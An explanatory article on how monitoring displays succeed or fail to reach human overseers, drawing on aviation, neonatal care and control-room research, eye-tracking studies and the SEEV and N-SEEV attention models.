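# Oversight displays and human attention: whether monitoring information reaches the people meant to act on it

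## What is an oversight display, and where can it fail to reach someone?

An oversight display is any screen, gauge, light, alert or log that lets a person supervise a process or an automated system. Examples include the airspeed scale in a cockpit, the heart-rate trace beside a hospital bed, the alarm panel in a power station and the log an engineer reads to find out what an AI system did overnight. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the system and intervene when needed. Most research on how overseers use these displays belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and much of it comes from aviation, medicine, process control and driving.

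A screen can show information that the person in front of it never takes in. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of US government and industry, analysed 18 accidents and incidents in which airline crews lost track of what their aircraft was doing. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) reports that in all 18, the crew's attention had moved away from the flight path beforehand. Some pilots had decided to do something else, such as paperwork, and others had become disoriented. The analysts also found alerts that worked badly, pilots who misunderstood the automation and sensors that supplied false data.

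### What counts as oversight

Laws and company policies often call for human oversight without defining it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition developed in a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

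Under that last clause, a person whose presence changes neither the likelihood nor the severity of harm has not provided effective oversight, however closely she watched. A passer-by who happens to spot a fault is useful, but this is not "deliberate" oversight, because nobody gave him the role, trained him for it or gave him the authority to stop anything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the people who hold the role are usually either experts in the task, who can judge whether an output is right, or specialists trained to detect AI failures.

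The information an overseer needs depends on the timescale. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for finding bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist correcting the tool's report on one patient needs that patient's images and the tool's output at that moment. A developer checking whether the tool has become less accurate since installation needs figures from many patients over days or weeks, and a compliance officer may work from patient reports. They each need a different display, and one that suits the radiologist could be useless to the developer.

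Gaube and colleagues wrote their definition for AI, but it applies just as well to a nurse watching a ward's heart monitors or a pilot supervising an autopilot.

### From sensor to action

A signal has to pass through a series of links before it is useful. The table uses a car's fuel warning light, which has all of these links, to show one way each can break. The right-hand column shows which of Gaube and colleagues' conditions for successful monitoring and intervention each link falls under.

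| Link | How it can fail with a fuel light | Condition for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | The float in the tank sticks, so the car registers a full tank | Information availability |
| Displayed | The sensor works but the bulb has burnt out | Information availability |
| Within reach | The rim of the steering wheel hides the light | Information availability |
| Looked at | The driver keeps her eyes on heavy traffic | Information detection |
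| Noticed | She glances at the dashboard for her speed and does not register the light | Information detection |
| Understood | She sees an amber symbol and takes it for a reminder about servicing | Information interpretation |
| Acted on | She knows she is low on fuel, but the next station is too far away | Oversight capability, intervention feasibility |

The early links are easy to take for granted. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979, a panel light showed the command sent to a valve, not the valve's position. Operators could not tell from the light whether the valve was open, however closely they watched it.

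A display may not be "within reach" of someone because it is too far away or because something blocks it. If a fleet manager in an office is responsible for a delivery van's fuel, a fuel light on the van's dashboard won't inform him, however well it works.

The last link in the framework has two parts because an overseer can fail to act for two reasons. She may lack the authority, skill or willingness to act, or the action may be unavailable, too slow or too costly at that moment. In both cases, the harm happens even though every earlier link worked.

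Some arithmetic shows why a chain like this is fragile. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the first link holds, *p*₂ the probability that the second holds given that the first did, and so on. The probability that the signal ends in action is then the product

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇.

If every link holds 95% of the time (an invented figure), *P* is about 0.70, so about three warnings in ten fail. The product also can't exceed its smallest term. If the driver looks at the dashboard in time in only 60% of cases, a more accurate fuel sensor can't raise *P* above 60%.

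Designers can sometimes bypass a link. A chime lets the driver notice the warning before she looks at anything, and a flash at the edge of her view can draw her eyes to the dashboard. Looking and noticing therefore don't always happen in the order the table shows. Designers can't bypass measuring, understanding or acting in this way.

### Looking without noticing

Whether monitoring information reaches someone depends partly on how human vision works. People see fine detail only in a small central region of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb held at arm's length, and they use this region to read text and small numbers. To see detail elsewhere, they move their eyes, which jump several times a second and pause between jumps. Each pause is called a fixation. Peripheral vision, which covers everything outside the central region, handles letters and digits poorly but responds well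 to movement and flicker.

Eccentricity is the angle between the point a person is looking at and the thing to be noticed. Suppose an operator is reading from the middle of a screen 60 centimetres away, and a status light sits 30 centimetres to one side. The light's eccentricity is the angle whose tangent is 30/60, or about 27 degrees. At that angle she may well notice the light if it starts to flash, but she will almost certainly miss a small digit changing from 7 to 4. According to Mumaw and Billman, pilots can notice a fast-moving airspeed or altitude scale from the corner of the eye, as well as the larger movements of the other pilot.

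People can look directly at something and not notice it. In the best-known demonstration, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in 1999, viewers followed part of the action in a video while a figure in a gorilla suit walked through the scene. Almost half of them, across all conditions, failed to notice the figure. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for missing something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. Expectations can also make people miss things. Mumaw and Billman cite the crash of Spanair Flight 5022, in which a visual check failed to reveal that the flaps were not set for take-off. A pilot who has found the flaps correctly set on thousands of earlier flights can easily miss that they are not.

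Change blindness is a related failure that involves memory. A change in full view usually produces a flicker of movement that attracts the eye. If the change happens during a blink, a screen refresh or a glance elsewhere, the person misses the flicker and has to compare what she sees now with what she remembers. People are bad at this, even when the change is large. An overseer can therefore miss a mode label or a number that changes while she is looking at another screen, because the new value looks as ordinary as the old one.

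Both phenomena can affect diligent, well-trained people. Concentrating hard on one task may make an overseer more prone to inattentional blindness. Mumaw and Billman describe an extreme form in accidents such as that of Tatarstan Airlines Flight 363, where a pilot, probably disoriented, pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the ground. Even a loud alarm, which doesn't require anyone to look at a display, can go unnoticed. In some of these accidents, the ground-proximity warning called out "terrain, terrain" for as long as ten seconds, but the pilot's actions didn't change.

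### Situation awareness

Researchers often use the term situation awareness to cover both noticing and understanding. The most cited definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided it into three levels. *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (Uhlarik and Comerford, 2002) explains them with the example of a pilot flying towards high ground. The pilot reaches the first level, perception, by seeing the terrain, the second, comprehension, by recognising that it is dangerous, and the third, projection, by estimating when the aircraft would hit it and when he has to turn. Endsley restricted the concept to things that change, so an air traffic controller's situation awareness includes the current positions of aircraft but not the number of airports in the sector.

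Researchers agree on little else about situation awareness. One special issue of the journal *Human Factors* contained nine articles on it, and each defined it differently. Endsley defines it as the knowledge a person has at a given moment, regardless of how the person acquired it. Others define it as a cycle in which people's knowledge guides where they look, and what they find changes their knowledge. Uhlarik and Comerford object that both accounts rely on concepts, such as attention and mental schemata, that are themselves poorly understood. Still others use the term only to describe behaviour, without claiming that it refers to anything in the mind.

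The dispute affects how one reads accident reports. AvBuyer (2024), an aviation trade magazine, describes a crash in which the crew became absorbed in a fault with the nose landing gear's position indicator and did not notice that the aircraft was descending until too late. The article gives the probable cause as a lack of situational awareness. It also quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's more informative explanation, that preoccupation with the fault distracted the crew from the instruments and "allowed the descent to go unnoticed". On this account, the crew was not watching the instruments. "Lack of situational awareness" would also fit a crew that watched the altimeter throughout but misread it, and that crew would need quite a different remedy.

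### How researchers tell whether a signal arrived

Eye tracking is the most direct way to study the middle links. A camera records where a person's gaze rests, and the researcher divides the scene into areas, such as individual instruments. Dwell time is the share of time the gaze spends on one area. It summarizes a person's priorities well over a whole flight or shift, but it doesn't show when the looks happened. A pilot who spends 10% of an hour on the airspeed might check it every few seconds or leave it alone for five minutes at a stretch, and the percentage would be the same. Researchers therefore also measure the longest gap between looks and the time to first fixation, which is the delay between an event and the person's first look at it. The SEEV model predicts where people will look from four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value.

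Mumaw and Billman think eye tracking is useful but object to using it as the only test of awareness. A pilot's eyes can rest on a display while he thinks about his holiday or works out a complicated radio instruction. The tracker also misses whatever he notices in his peripheral vision, and a fixation doesn't show whether he understood what he saw.

Their best evidence is an earlier study that Mumaw ran with Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens. The experimenters put a Boeing 747-400's automation into a mode that held altitude, so the aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point. Of 20 pilots, four made sure the correct mode was in place before that point. Nine looked directly at the wrong mode on the display and did nothing. Anyone judging by dwell time alone would have rated those nine as good monitors. The remaining seven apparently never looked at the mode.

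Someone who never looked at an indicator was probably unaware of it, though she may have noticed it in her peripheral vision. Even if she did look at it, she may not have been aware of it.

Staged events test more of the chain. The experimenter inserts a fault or an unusual reading and measures the miss rate, which is the share of such events that the participant fails to notice. The miss rate is closer to what an employer or a regulator cares about, but a miss does not show which link failed, and participants who know they are in an experiment may expect trouble more than they would during ordinary work. A participant can also achieve a low miss rate just by reporting faults very often.

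For this reason researchers count false alarms too. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, and the standard theory of such tasks scores a person's ability to tell faults from normal operation as

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Take two overseers who each catch 80% of faults, so that both have a miss rate of 20%. If one raises a false alarm on 5% of normal cases and the other on 40%, their scores are about 2.5 and 1.1. The second is much worse at the job, and the miss rate alone conceals it.

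Another approach is to ask people what they know about the situation. In the most common version, the experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the screens and asks about its current state, such as an aircraft's altitude. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, put such questions to air traffic controllers who were watching replays of real errors. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found more evidence of validity for this technique than for any alternative. It found much less for asking people to rate their own awareness, which seems to reflect how confident and busy they feel. But freezing the simulation interrupts the work, and a question about altitude may prompt the participant to watch the altitude from then on. The technique also needs a simulator, which Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological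 measurement of situation awareness*, give as a reason to look for signs of awareness in brain activity instead. While participants worked, the researchers recorded electrical activity in the brains of 29 and blood oxygenation in the brains of 24, including 18 who had both.

Correct answers do not guarantee good performance either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. This is roughly what we would expect if acting on information is a separate step that can fail on its own.

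Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the gold standard, because a pilot who corrects the mode in time has presumably seen and understood it. But Uhlarik and Comerford point out that competent performance can also come from luck or from automation doing the task. And when a pilot takes no action, the record of actions doesn't show why. The 747 experimenters therefore collected several kinds of evidence from the same pilots. They recorded gaze and actions, and also asked the pilots how each descent mode behaves, to check whether a pilot who had read the label knew enough to see that it was wrong.

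## What decides where an overseer looks?

An overseer with several displays can read only one at a time. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) described this as a sampling problem in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*. When two sources of information are far enough apart, a person has to look at them in turn, and an experimenter can record how often the person looks at each. John Senders, who led this work, found that people look at an instrument roughly as often as it changes.

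### Senders's dials

He reasoned from signal theory. Under the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, someone reconstructing a fluctuating signal from separate readings has to take them at least twice as often as the signal's fastest component repeats. The frequency of that component is the signal's bandwidth, *W*. If a pointer's fastest back-and-forth swings take two seconds, its bandwidth is 0.5 hertz (cycles per second), and an observer needs to look at it at least once a second.

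In the experiment that Senders published in 1964, five undergraduates watched four dials whose pointers moved at random, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 hertz. They pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold, and they did this for an hour a day on 30 days while a camera filmed their eyes. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, give the line that fitted the results as

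glances per second = 0.05 + 2.44 × *W*,

with a correlation of .98. On this line, the slowest dial got a glance about every four seconds and the fastest about 1.6 glances a second. The slope is a little steeper than the 2 that the theorem predicts.

Senders's later experiments used six dials and five high-school students. The line was just as straight but much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61 × *W*. The fastest pointer had sixteen times the bandwidth of the slowest but got only about 2.4 times as many glances. The students looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the theorem requires and at the fastest about half as often. The six dials had the same total bandwidth as the earlier four, so a heavier information load doesn't obviously explain the difference. Senders suggested that people went back to check the very slow dials because their readings were hard to keep in memory. People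 may read a pointer's speed as well as its position, which would halve the number of looks they need, but this would have applied in both experiments and so can't explain why the slopes differed.

This influential result came from only ten participants. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 university students, who each watched seven 90-second videos. The slope ranged from 0.61 for the first video a student saw to 0.68 for the last, so the flatter line held up.

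They also recorded the pointers and people's eye movements together, which the technology of the 1960s did not allow. People did not look at regular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. Fast pointers drew looks even while moving away from the threshold. *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), a further experiment with Senders's task, concludes that bandwidth and salience both guide attention. A busy instrument therefore attracts looks both because the observer has learned to expect changes there and because movement catches her eye. Neither effect draws attention to an oversight display that stays still for hours.

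Eisma and colleagues also varied the arrangement of the dials. With the fastest dials in the middle of the screen, the slope rose to 1.00, and with the fastest at the corners it fell to 0.44. Students glanced at the fastest dial 0.55 times a second in the first arrangement and 0.43 in the second, and at the slowest 0.13 and 0.25 times a second. They caught 53% of threshold crossings in the first arrangement and 48% in the second, a much smaller difference. The screen was only about 31 degrees wide, so these effects appeared even though nobody had to turn their head. A habit of looking at the centre of a screen may be part of the cause, but this design can't separate it from the effort of moving the eyes.

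### The four terms of SEEV

The dials in these experiments were all equally important, but in most workplaces some displays matter more than others. Researchers have long disagreed about how much this affects where people look. In an early study of 40 pilots making landings, Paul Fitts and his co-workers used the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. The psychologist Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots might instead have been looking at the instruments that moved fastest. Nobody could check this because Fitts's team hadn't recorded the instrument readings.

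The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and his co-workers developed, includes both influences. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates a person at work. Their formula for the probability of attending to an area is

*P* = *s* × *S* − *ef* × *EF* + *ex* × *EX* + *v* × *V*.

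The capital letters describe the display, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property affects the person.

In this software, *salience* (*S*) is a property of an event, so a display has it only while presenting an alert. The analyst rates the event's salience from 1, for a change that doesn't make the display brighter, to 4, for repeated flashing.

*Effort* (*EF*) is the work of moving the eyes or head to the display, and it is the only term that reduces looking. The software divides the angle between the current point of gaze and the display by 90 degrees, so a display 45 degrees away scores 0.5, and anything at 90 degrees or more scores 1. A panel directly to the operator's side therefore gets the same score as one behind her back, and the formula doesn't cover a panel in another room.

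*Expectancy* (*EX*) is how likely the person thinks something there is to change. Analysts use the display's actual rate of change as a stand-in, as Senders did. A steady change counts as no change. For example, an altimeter's expectancy is zero during a descent at a constant rate because the pilot already knows what it will show. People overseeing automation that rarely fails have little reason to expect anything new, a problem researchers study as complacency.

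*Value* (*V*) is how important it is to see what the display shows, or how serious it would be to miss it. The analyst multiplies the importance of each task by the display's relevance to that task and adds up the results. Gore and colleagues give the example of a pilot for whom avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display is relevant only to the second task, with a relevance of 0.4, so its value is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

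Only tasks a person is currently doing count towards value. If an overseer stops supervising to write a report, a panel that serves only supervision has a value of zero until she resumes supervising, no matter how serious the faults it might show.

Three dial-watching experiments by Michael Fleetwood, described by Eisma and colleagues, provide some direct evidence that all four terms matter. The time people spent on a dial depended on its bandwidth, whether it flashed, how many points they could earn from it and a delay before they could see it. However, each experiment had only five participants.

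### Moving a panel to the side wall

An invented example shows how the terms combine. An operator in a water-treatment plant has a main screen, a message screen and an oversight panel that reports on automatic chemical dosing. All three are quiet, so salience is zero, and every weight is 1. The panel is initially 18 degrees from the main screen, which gives an effort of 0.2. Moving it to a side wall 72 degrees away raises the effort to 0.8.

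| Display | Expectancy | Value | Effort, before and after | Score, before and after | Share of looks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main screen | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0, 0 | 1.8, 1.8 | 55%, 67% |
| Message screen | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 18%, 22% |
| Oversight panel | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.3 | 27%, 11% |

Each display's share of looks is its score divided by the total for all three, because the raw scores don't add up to 1. The example also measures effort from the main screen throughout, whereas the software recalculates it from wherever the eyes are.

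The panel's share falls from 27% to 11%, although its content and importance have not changed. If the plant's managers told the operator that the panel matters more than anything else in the room, raising its value to the maximum of 1.0, its share would rise to only 17%.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the weights. If effort counts for half as much, the panel's share falls from 29% to 22%. A designer who doesn't know the weights can predict that the operator will look at the panel less often after the move, but not how much less. A flashing alert would add salience and might well draw the operator's eyes to the wall, but it wouldn't help with a slow drift that never sets off the alert.

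### From looking to missing

SEEV predicts where people look over a stretch of time, but an employer usually wants to know whether the overseer will notice a particular event. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) used an extension called N-SEEV, where the N stands for noticing, to predict how often pilots would miss unexpected events.

The simulation first moves an imaginary gaze around a cockpit according to SEEV. An event with its own salience, expectancy and value then appears, such as a warning light on the panel or an aircraft on the runway. The program records how long the gaze takes to reach the event, which will be short if the gaze was already nearby. Wickens and colleagues ran each scenario 1,000 times to get a spread of noticing times. They assumed two fixations a second and counted the event as missed if the gaze hadn't reached it within 7.5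 seconds.

A simplified version needs only a line of arithmetic. In 7.5 seconds, the gaze makes 15 fixations. Let *p* be the probability that any one of them lands on the event, and assume that each is independent of the others. Then

probability of a miss = (1 − *p*)¹⁵.

The miss rate is about 74% for a display that gets 2% of fixations and about 21% for one that gets 10%. Moving the operator's panel in the earlier example from beside the main screen to the side wall would raise its miss rate from about 1% to about 17%.

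Treating fixations as independent makes these numbers too optimistic if people look in bursts, as they often do. An operator working through a procedure may keep her eyes on the main screen for all 15 fixations, whatever share of fixations the panel gets on average.

The 74% also depends on the time limit, and would fall to 55% if the operator had 15 seconds. The simulation also counts the event as noticed whenever the operator looks at it, but Mumaw and Billman warn that a person may look at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it.

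### How well the models fit

SEEV has predicted dwell time well. Wickens and colleagues report that it accounted for more than 90% of the variance in how pilots divided their gaze among displays in three studies of general aviation (mostly private flying in light aircraft), and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. Analysts have to judge each display's expectancy and value before running the model, so these figures partly reflect how good their judgment was. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, report that SEEV and its noticing extension also performed well in supervisory monitoring, with or without other tasks.

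The evidence on noticing is weaker. Wickens and colleagues first fitted N-SEEV to an experiment by Mark Nikolic, James Orr and Nadine Sarter on mode changes. Wickens's team tried different settings and got the best match, with correlations above .95, at 2 fixations a second and a 7.5-second limit. These correlations are much weaker evidence for the model because the team chose the settings to produce them.

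They then compared the model's predictions with miss rates they had pooled from 25 flight-simulator studies. The pooled data let them compare events outside the window with events in the cockpit, total surprises with events that followed an earlier failure, and pilots who had a "highway in the sky" with pilots who didn't. A highway in the sky is a display that draws the planned route as a path to fly along. The model got the direction of all three differences right, and its six predictions were all within 14 percentage points of the observed rates. The correlation between predicted and observed miss rates was .73.

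The correlation of .73 is based on only six conditions, and with so few it would have to be about .81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also chose those conditions after seeing the data. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues acknowledge this in a conference version of the work, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009), where they call their method "postdictive" and accept that critics could object to the selection. They argue that they picked conditions with plenty of data and large effects, which gave the model a harder test than conditions with no difference to predict.

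This is a fair point about the size of the effects, but it doesn't address the tuning. In the journal version, they write that there was "no firm basis" for the 7.5-second limit other than that it fitted best. It fitted the mode-change experiment best and also gave the best correlation with the pooled miss rates, so the limit was based partly on the data that were supposed to test it. The pooled results also depend on how the data are sorted. The conference paper reports that pilots missed more events outside the window than inside the cockpit, while the journal version reports the reverse.

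Wickens and colleagues also caution that all the data came from simulators and that some comparisons mixed two influences. For instance, more of the total surprises came from studies with a highway-in-the-sky display, which itself made pilots miss more. They also suggest that the first failure people meet may differ in kind from later ones, because it may not have occurred to them before that anything could fail. The model treats this difference as a small change in expectancy, and it underestimated the effect.

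On this evidence, N-SEEV is reasonable for comparing two layouts but poor at forecasting a miss rate. Wickens and colleagues similarly say that models of this kind can often identify poor designs but may not find the best one. They used the model to assess a proposed procedure in which pilots would use a traffic display to keep their distance from other aircraft. It predicted that pilots would miss 52% of completely unexpected events outside the window, and 83% if they were also dealing with an engine failure. The prediction that an engine failure would increase misses is more credible than either percentage.

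### Mode labels in the cockpit

The 747 data came from Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens's experiment on whether airline pilots keep track of their automation. An autopilot can control an aircraft in many ways, called modes, and short labels on the main flight display show which ones are active. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted in the flight-safety magazine AeroSafety World (2008). The same researchers found that some pilots misunderstood where certain modes got their target altitudes.

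*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) explains why the research team suspected that pilots weren't watching the mode labels. A pilot selects a mode on one panel, but the label that confirms it appears on a different display, so a pilot who watches herself press the button may never check the result. Some modes also change without any action by the pilot, so she has no particular reason to look.

Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a 747-400 simulator. The experimenters used real checklists and had someone play air traffic control. They changed the runway and the altitude restrictions, which forced the pilots to reset the automation. Three times, they also artificially altered a mode label to see whether the pilot would notice.

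The pilots watched basic flight information, such as airspeed and altitude, far more than the mode labels. They often didn't check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. This is roughly what SEEV would predict for a small label that seldom changes. But some pilots looked at a label without understanding what it meant for the aircraft's path, and the researchers traced part of the problem to gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the modes.

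Knowledge affects where people look as well as what they understand. Mumaw describes monitoring as closely tied to what a pilot knows about the system's behaviour. A pilot who knows that the autopilot is about to capture an altitude can look at the label at the right moment. SEEV's usual measure of expectancy, the rate at which a display changes, does not account for this kind of timing. That may be one reason the model fitted the 747 data less well than the light-aircraft data, although the two sets of studies differed in many other ways.

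A second pilot helps less when both pilots look in the same places. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) found that when the flying pilot looked less at the main flight instruments and more at the navigation display, the monitoring pilot did the same. Jarvis suggests that some accidents that investigators attributed to inadequate monitoring may have involved two people watching the same thing. If two pilots each missed 52% of events and looked around independently, both would miss the same event 27% of the time. The figure would probably be higher for pilots whose attention moves together. The 747 experiment doesn't show how a normal crew would have done, because one of the experimenters took the second pilot's role.

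The display highlights the label of a new mode to draw attention to it. The experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter helps explain why this can fail. They varied the screen's clutter and layout and the salience of simulated mode changes, and measured how quickly and how often people noticed the changes. A highlight attracted less attention when the background had a similar colour or when other things on the screen were moving. Both conditions are common on a cockpit display in flight, so an alert that everyone notices on an otherwise empty test screen could easily go unseen there. Salience ratings like those in the NASA software would not reveal this problem, because they depend only on the type of change.

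### Reading a monitor in neonatal intensive care

Researchers have studied which displays get neglected for decades in aviation, but much less at the bedside. In *What most captures the physician's interest when evaluating a multiparameter monitor*, Assunção, Barros and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 80 physicians with experience in intensive care for newborns. Each physician read a short case about a premature baby on a ventilator, then watched a 30-second video of the baby's monitor, which showed normal readings, a fast heart rate or too much oxygen in the blood.

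Within three seconds, 93% of the physicians had looked at the heart rate and 86% at the pulse wave, a trace from the oxygen sensor. Only 48% had looked at the respiratory rate, 31% at the temperature and 26% at the respiration curve. By ten seconds, 98% had looked at the blood pressure and 91% at the temperature, but more than a quarter still hadn't looked at the respiration curve.

This order did not clearly depend on which of the three cases a physician saw. In the case with too much oxygen, 61% looked at the oxygen reading within three seconds, compared with 88% when everything was normal. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and the overall test for such a difference was not significant, so the drop may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that physicians looked at the oxygen reading sooner when it was abnormal.

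Physicians may have looked first at the heart rate because it mattered most. It is a vital sign that can call for immediate action, and doctors often judge a baby's breathing by watching the chest. But the heart rate was also a number readable at a glance, shown in bright green on black at the top right of the screen. The respiration curve was lower down, in white, and took more effort to interpret. Assunção and colleagues mention all of these as possible reasons. In SEEV's terms, the heart rate had the advantage in value, salience and effort, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

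The physicians also had an easier task than they would on a ward. They had already had 20 seconds to study a picture of the monitor, and they had nothing to do during the video except look at it. Even so, about three-quarters of them hadn't yet looked at the respiration curve after three seconds, which may be all the time a doctor has when glancing up between two other jobs. Showing the same readings with the heart rate and the respiration curve swapped, much as Eisma and colleagues moved the dials, would help to separate the effect of importance from that of layout.

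## How much does the position of a display change what is noticed?

Experimenters can isolate the effect of position by showing people signals at different angles from where they are looking. Walters, Wickens and colleagues (2016), in *Field of View Issues on the Flight Deck*, combined results from 28 studies of this kind that used tasks typical of a flight deck. People had to detect a signal in some tasks and tell signals apart in others. They generally did worse as the angle grew, and the decline was steeper when they had to keep their eyes still.

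At 15 degrees, people missed 14% of signals and got 21% of the discriminations wrong. Cockpit designers treat this angle as the edge of the "primary field of view", the area meant for the most important indications. The pooled results show no consistent drop in performance just beyond it, which suggests it doesn't mark a limit of human vision. Moving a warning light from 16 degrees to 14 therefore gains little, and pilots could still miss it at 14, given the miss rate at 15.

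The 14% is an average over very different signals. Walters and colleagues report that expectancy and salience strongly affected how well people did away from the centre. A pilot could miss a small symbol that she has never seen change much more often than a flashing light that she is waiting for, even if the two are side by side. The overseer's other work matters too. A control-room operator with time to look around can turn her eyes to a display at a large angle, but a driver who has to watch heavy traffic depends on peripheral vision for anything on the dashboard.

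### Where the rules put a warning

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every flight, navigation and engine instrument in an airliner to be plainly visible to the pilot, with as little movement as practicable from her normal position and line of sight. The FAA's *Field-of-View* (2013), a chapter in a compendium of rules and guidance on cockpit displays, sets the normal line of sight at 15 degrees below the horizontal. The best area for a display extends 15 degrees from that line in every direction, and the outer limit is 35 degrees to either side, 40 degrees up and 20 degrees down. On a panel 74 centimetres from the pilot's eyes, 15 degrees to the side is about 20 centimetres and 35 degrees is about 52 centimetres.

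The position an indication needs depends on how urgent it is.

| Indication | Where FAA guidance puts it |
|---|---|
| Master warning and master caution lights, which tell the pilot to check for a specific alert | Each pilot's primary field of view |
| Time-critical warnings, such as "pull up" | Each pilot's primary field of view, with a distinctive voice message or tone |
| Some other alerts in smaller aeroplanes | Up to 35 degrees away, if a distinctive tone or a master light within 15 degrees accompanies them and a pilot has evaluated the arrangement |
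| Moving maps and secondary engine readings in large helicopters | A secondary area, close enough to limit head turning |

Documents use these terms less consistently than the table does. Some FAA documents distinguish a "primary optimum" from a "primary maximum" field of view, while others refer only to the primary field of view. Human-factors reports usually use "primary field of view" to mean the 15-degree area. A light at 30 degrees can therefore be inside or outside the primary field of view, depending on the definition. FAA has also updated some of the guidance since 2013. For instance, *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014) is a newer edition of a circular that the compendium quotes.

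A bigger problem is that these angles are measured from the pilot's normal line of sight, whereas eccentricity is measured from wherever she is looking. Suppose a warning light is 10 degrees to the left of the normal line, well within the recommended area. If the pilot is typing a route into a keypad 35 degrees to the right, the light is 45 degrees from her gaze. The required voice message or tone helps here because she can hear it wherever she is looking. FAA guidance also prefers the main flight display for time-critical warnings because the pilot "constantly scans" it. Where pilots regularly look is probably a better guide than the angle alone.

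Staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, use a guideline called NUREG-0700 to review control-room interfaces and the style guides that designers write for particular plants. The third revision, issued in July 2020, covers individual displays and controls as well as larger systems, including alarms and group-view displays, which several operators can read together. Control-room operators stand up, walk about and talk to colleagues, so designers can't plan the room around a single line of sight as they can for a pilot's seat.

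### Events inside and outside the cockpit

Display position matters most for safety when something unexpected happens. The fullest figures for such events come from 25 flight-simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled in 2009 to test the N-SEEV model. They had also hoped to use accident reports, but in nearly all of the relevant accidents the pilots eventually noticed the problem, and the flight recorders rarely showed when.

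The simulated events included an aircraft or radio tower in the flight path, traffic on the runway and a warning light on the instrument panel. Pilots missed 32% of them overall. They missed 39% of events inside the cockpit and 29% of those outside, but this gap depended on whether they had already encountered a failure in the same experiment.

| Location of event | First surprise | Event after an earlier failure | All events |
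|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% | 29% |

The last column includes studies that the researchers couldn't sort by both location and expectancy, which is why the cockpit figure there is below 41%.

Pilots missed more events inside the cockpit than outside only when the events were partly expected. For first surprises, they missed more outside, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Pilots who had already seen one thing go wrong missed less than half as many outside events as those facing a first surprise, but just as many inside. Wickens and colleagues were surprised that expectancy made no difference inside the cockpit, and they suspect that other differences between the studies cancelled out its effect.

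The figures for first surprises have a similar problem, because many of the outside events came from studies with a highway-in-the-sky display. Pilots with this display missed 55% of completely unexpected events outside the window, compared with 33% for pilots without it. The 33% is lower than the 41% for first surprises in the cockpit, so without the highway displays, the outside view might have had an advantage for first surprises too. This comparison is rough because the numbers come from different studies.

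These results also do not isolate the effect of position, as changing the angle of one signal would. An aircraft on the runway and a warning light differ in size, shape and meaning. Pilots already have a reason to watch the outside view, because the FAA recommends that they look outside the cockpit more than half the time.

The miss rate varied even more between phases of flight. Pilots missed 47% of events in cruise, 39% on approach and 20% while taxiing. The highest rate, 50%, was for departures, but it came from a single study of eight pilots. Wickens and colleagues suggest that pilots are more alert near an airport during arrival and taxiing. If so, a warning light in the same position may be much easier to miss in cruise than while taxiing.

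### The cost of a head-up display

A head-up display shortens the distance between flight data and the view outside by putting one on top of the other. It shows speed, altitude and other data on a glass panel in the pilot's forward view. Blundell (2020) cites a large body of evidence that pilots follow their route better, and detect traffic and changes in the symbols better, when the display uses conformal symbols, which line up with what they represent. An example is a horizon line drawn over the real horizon.

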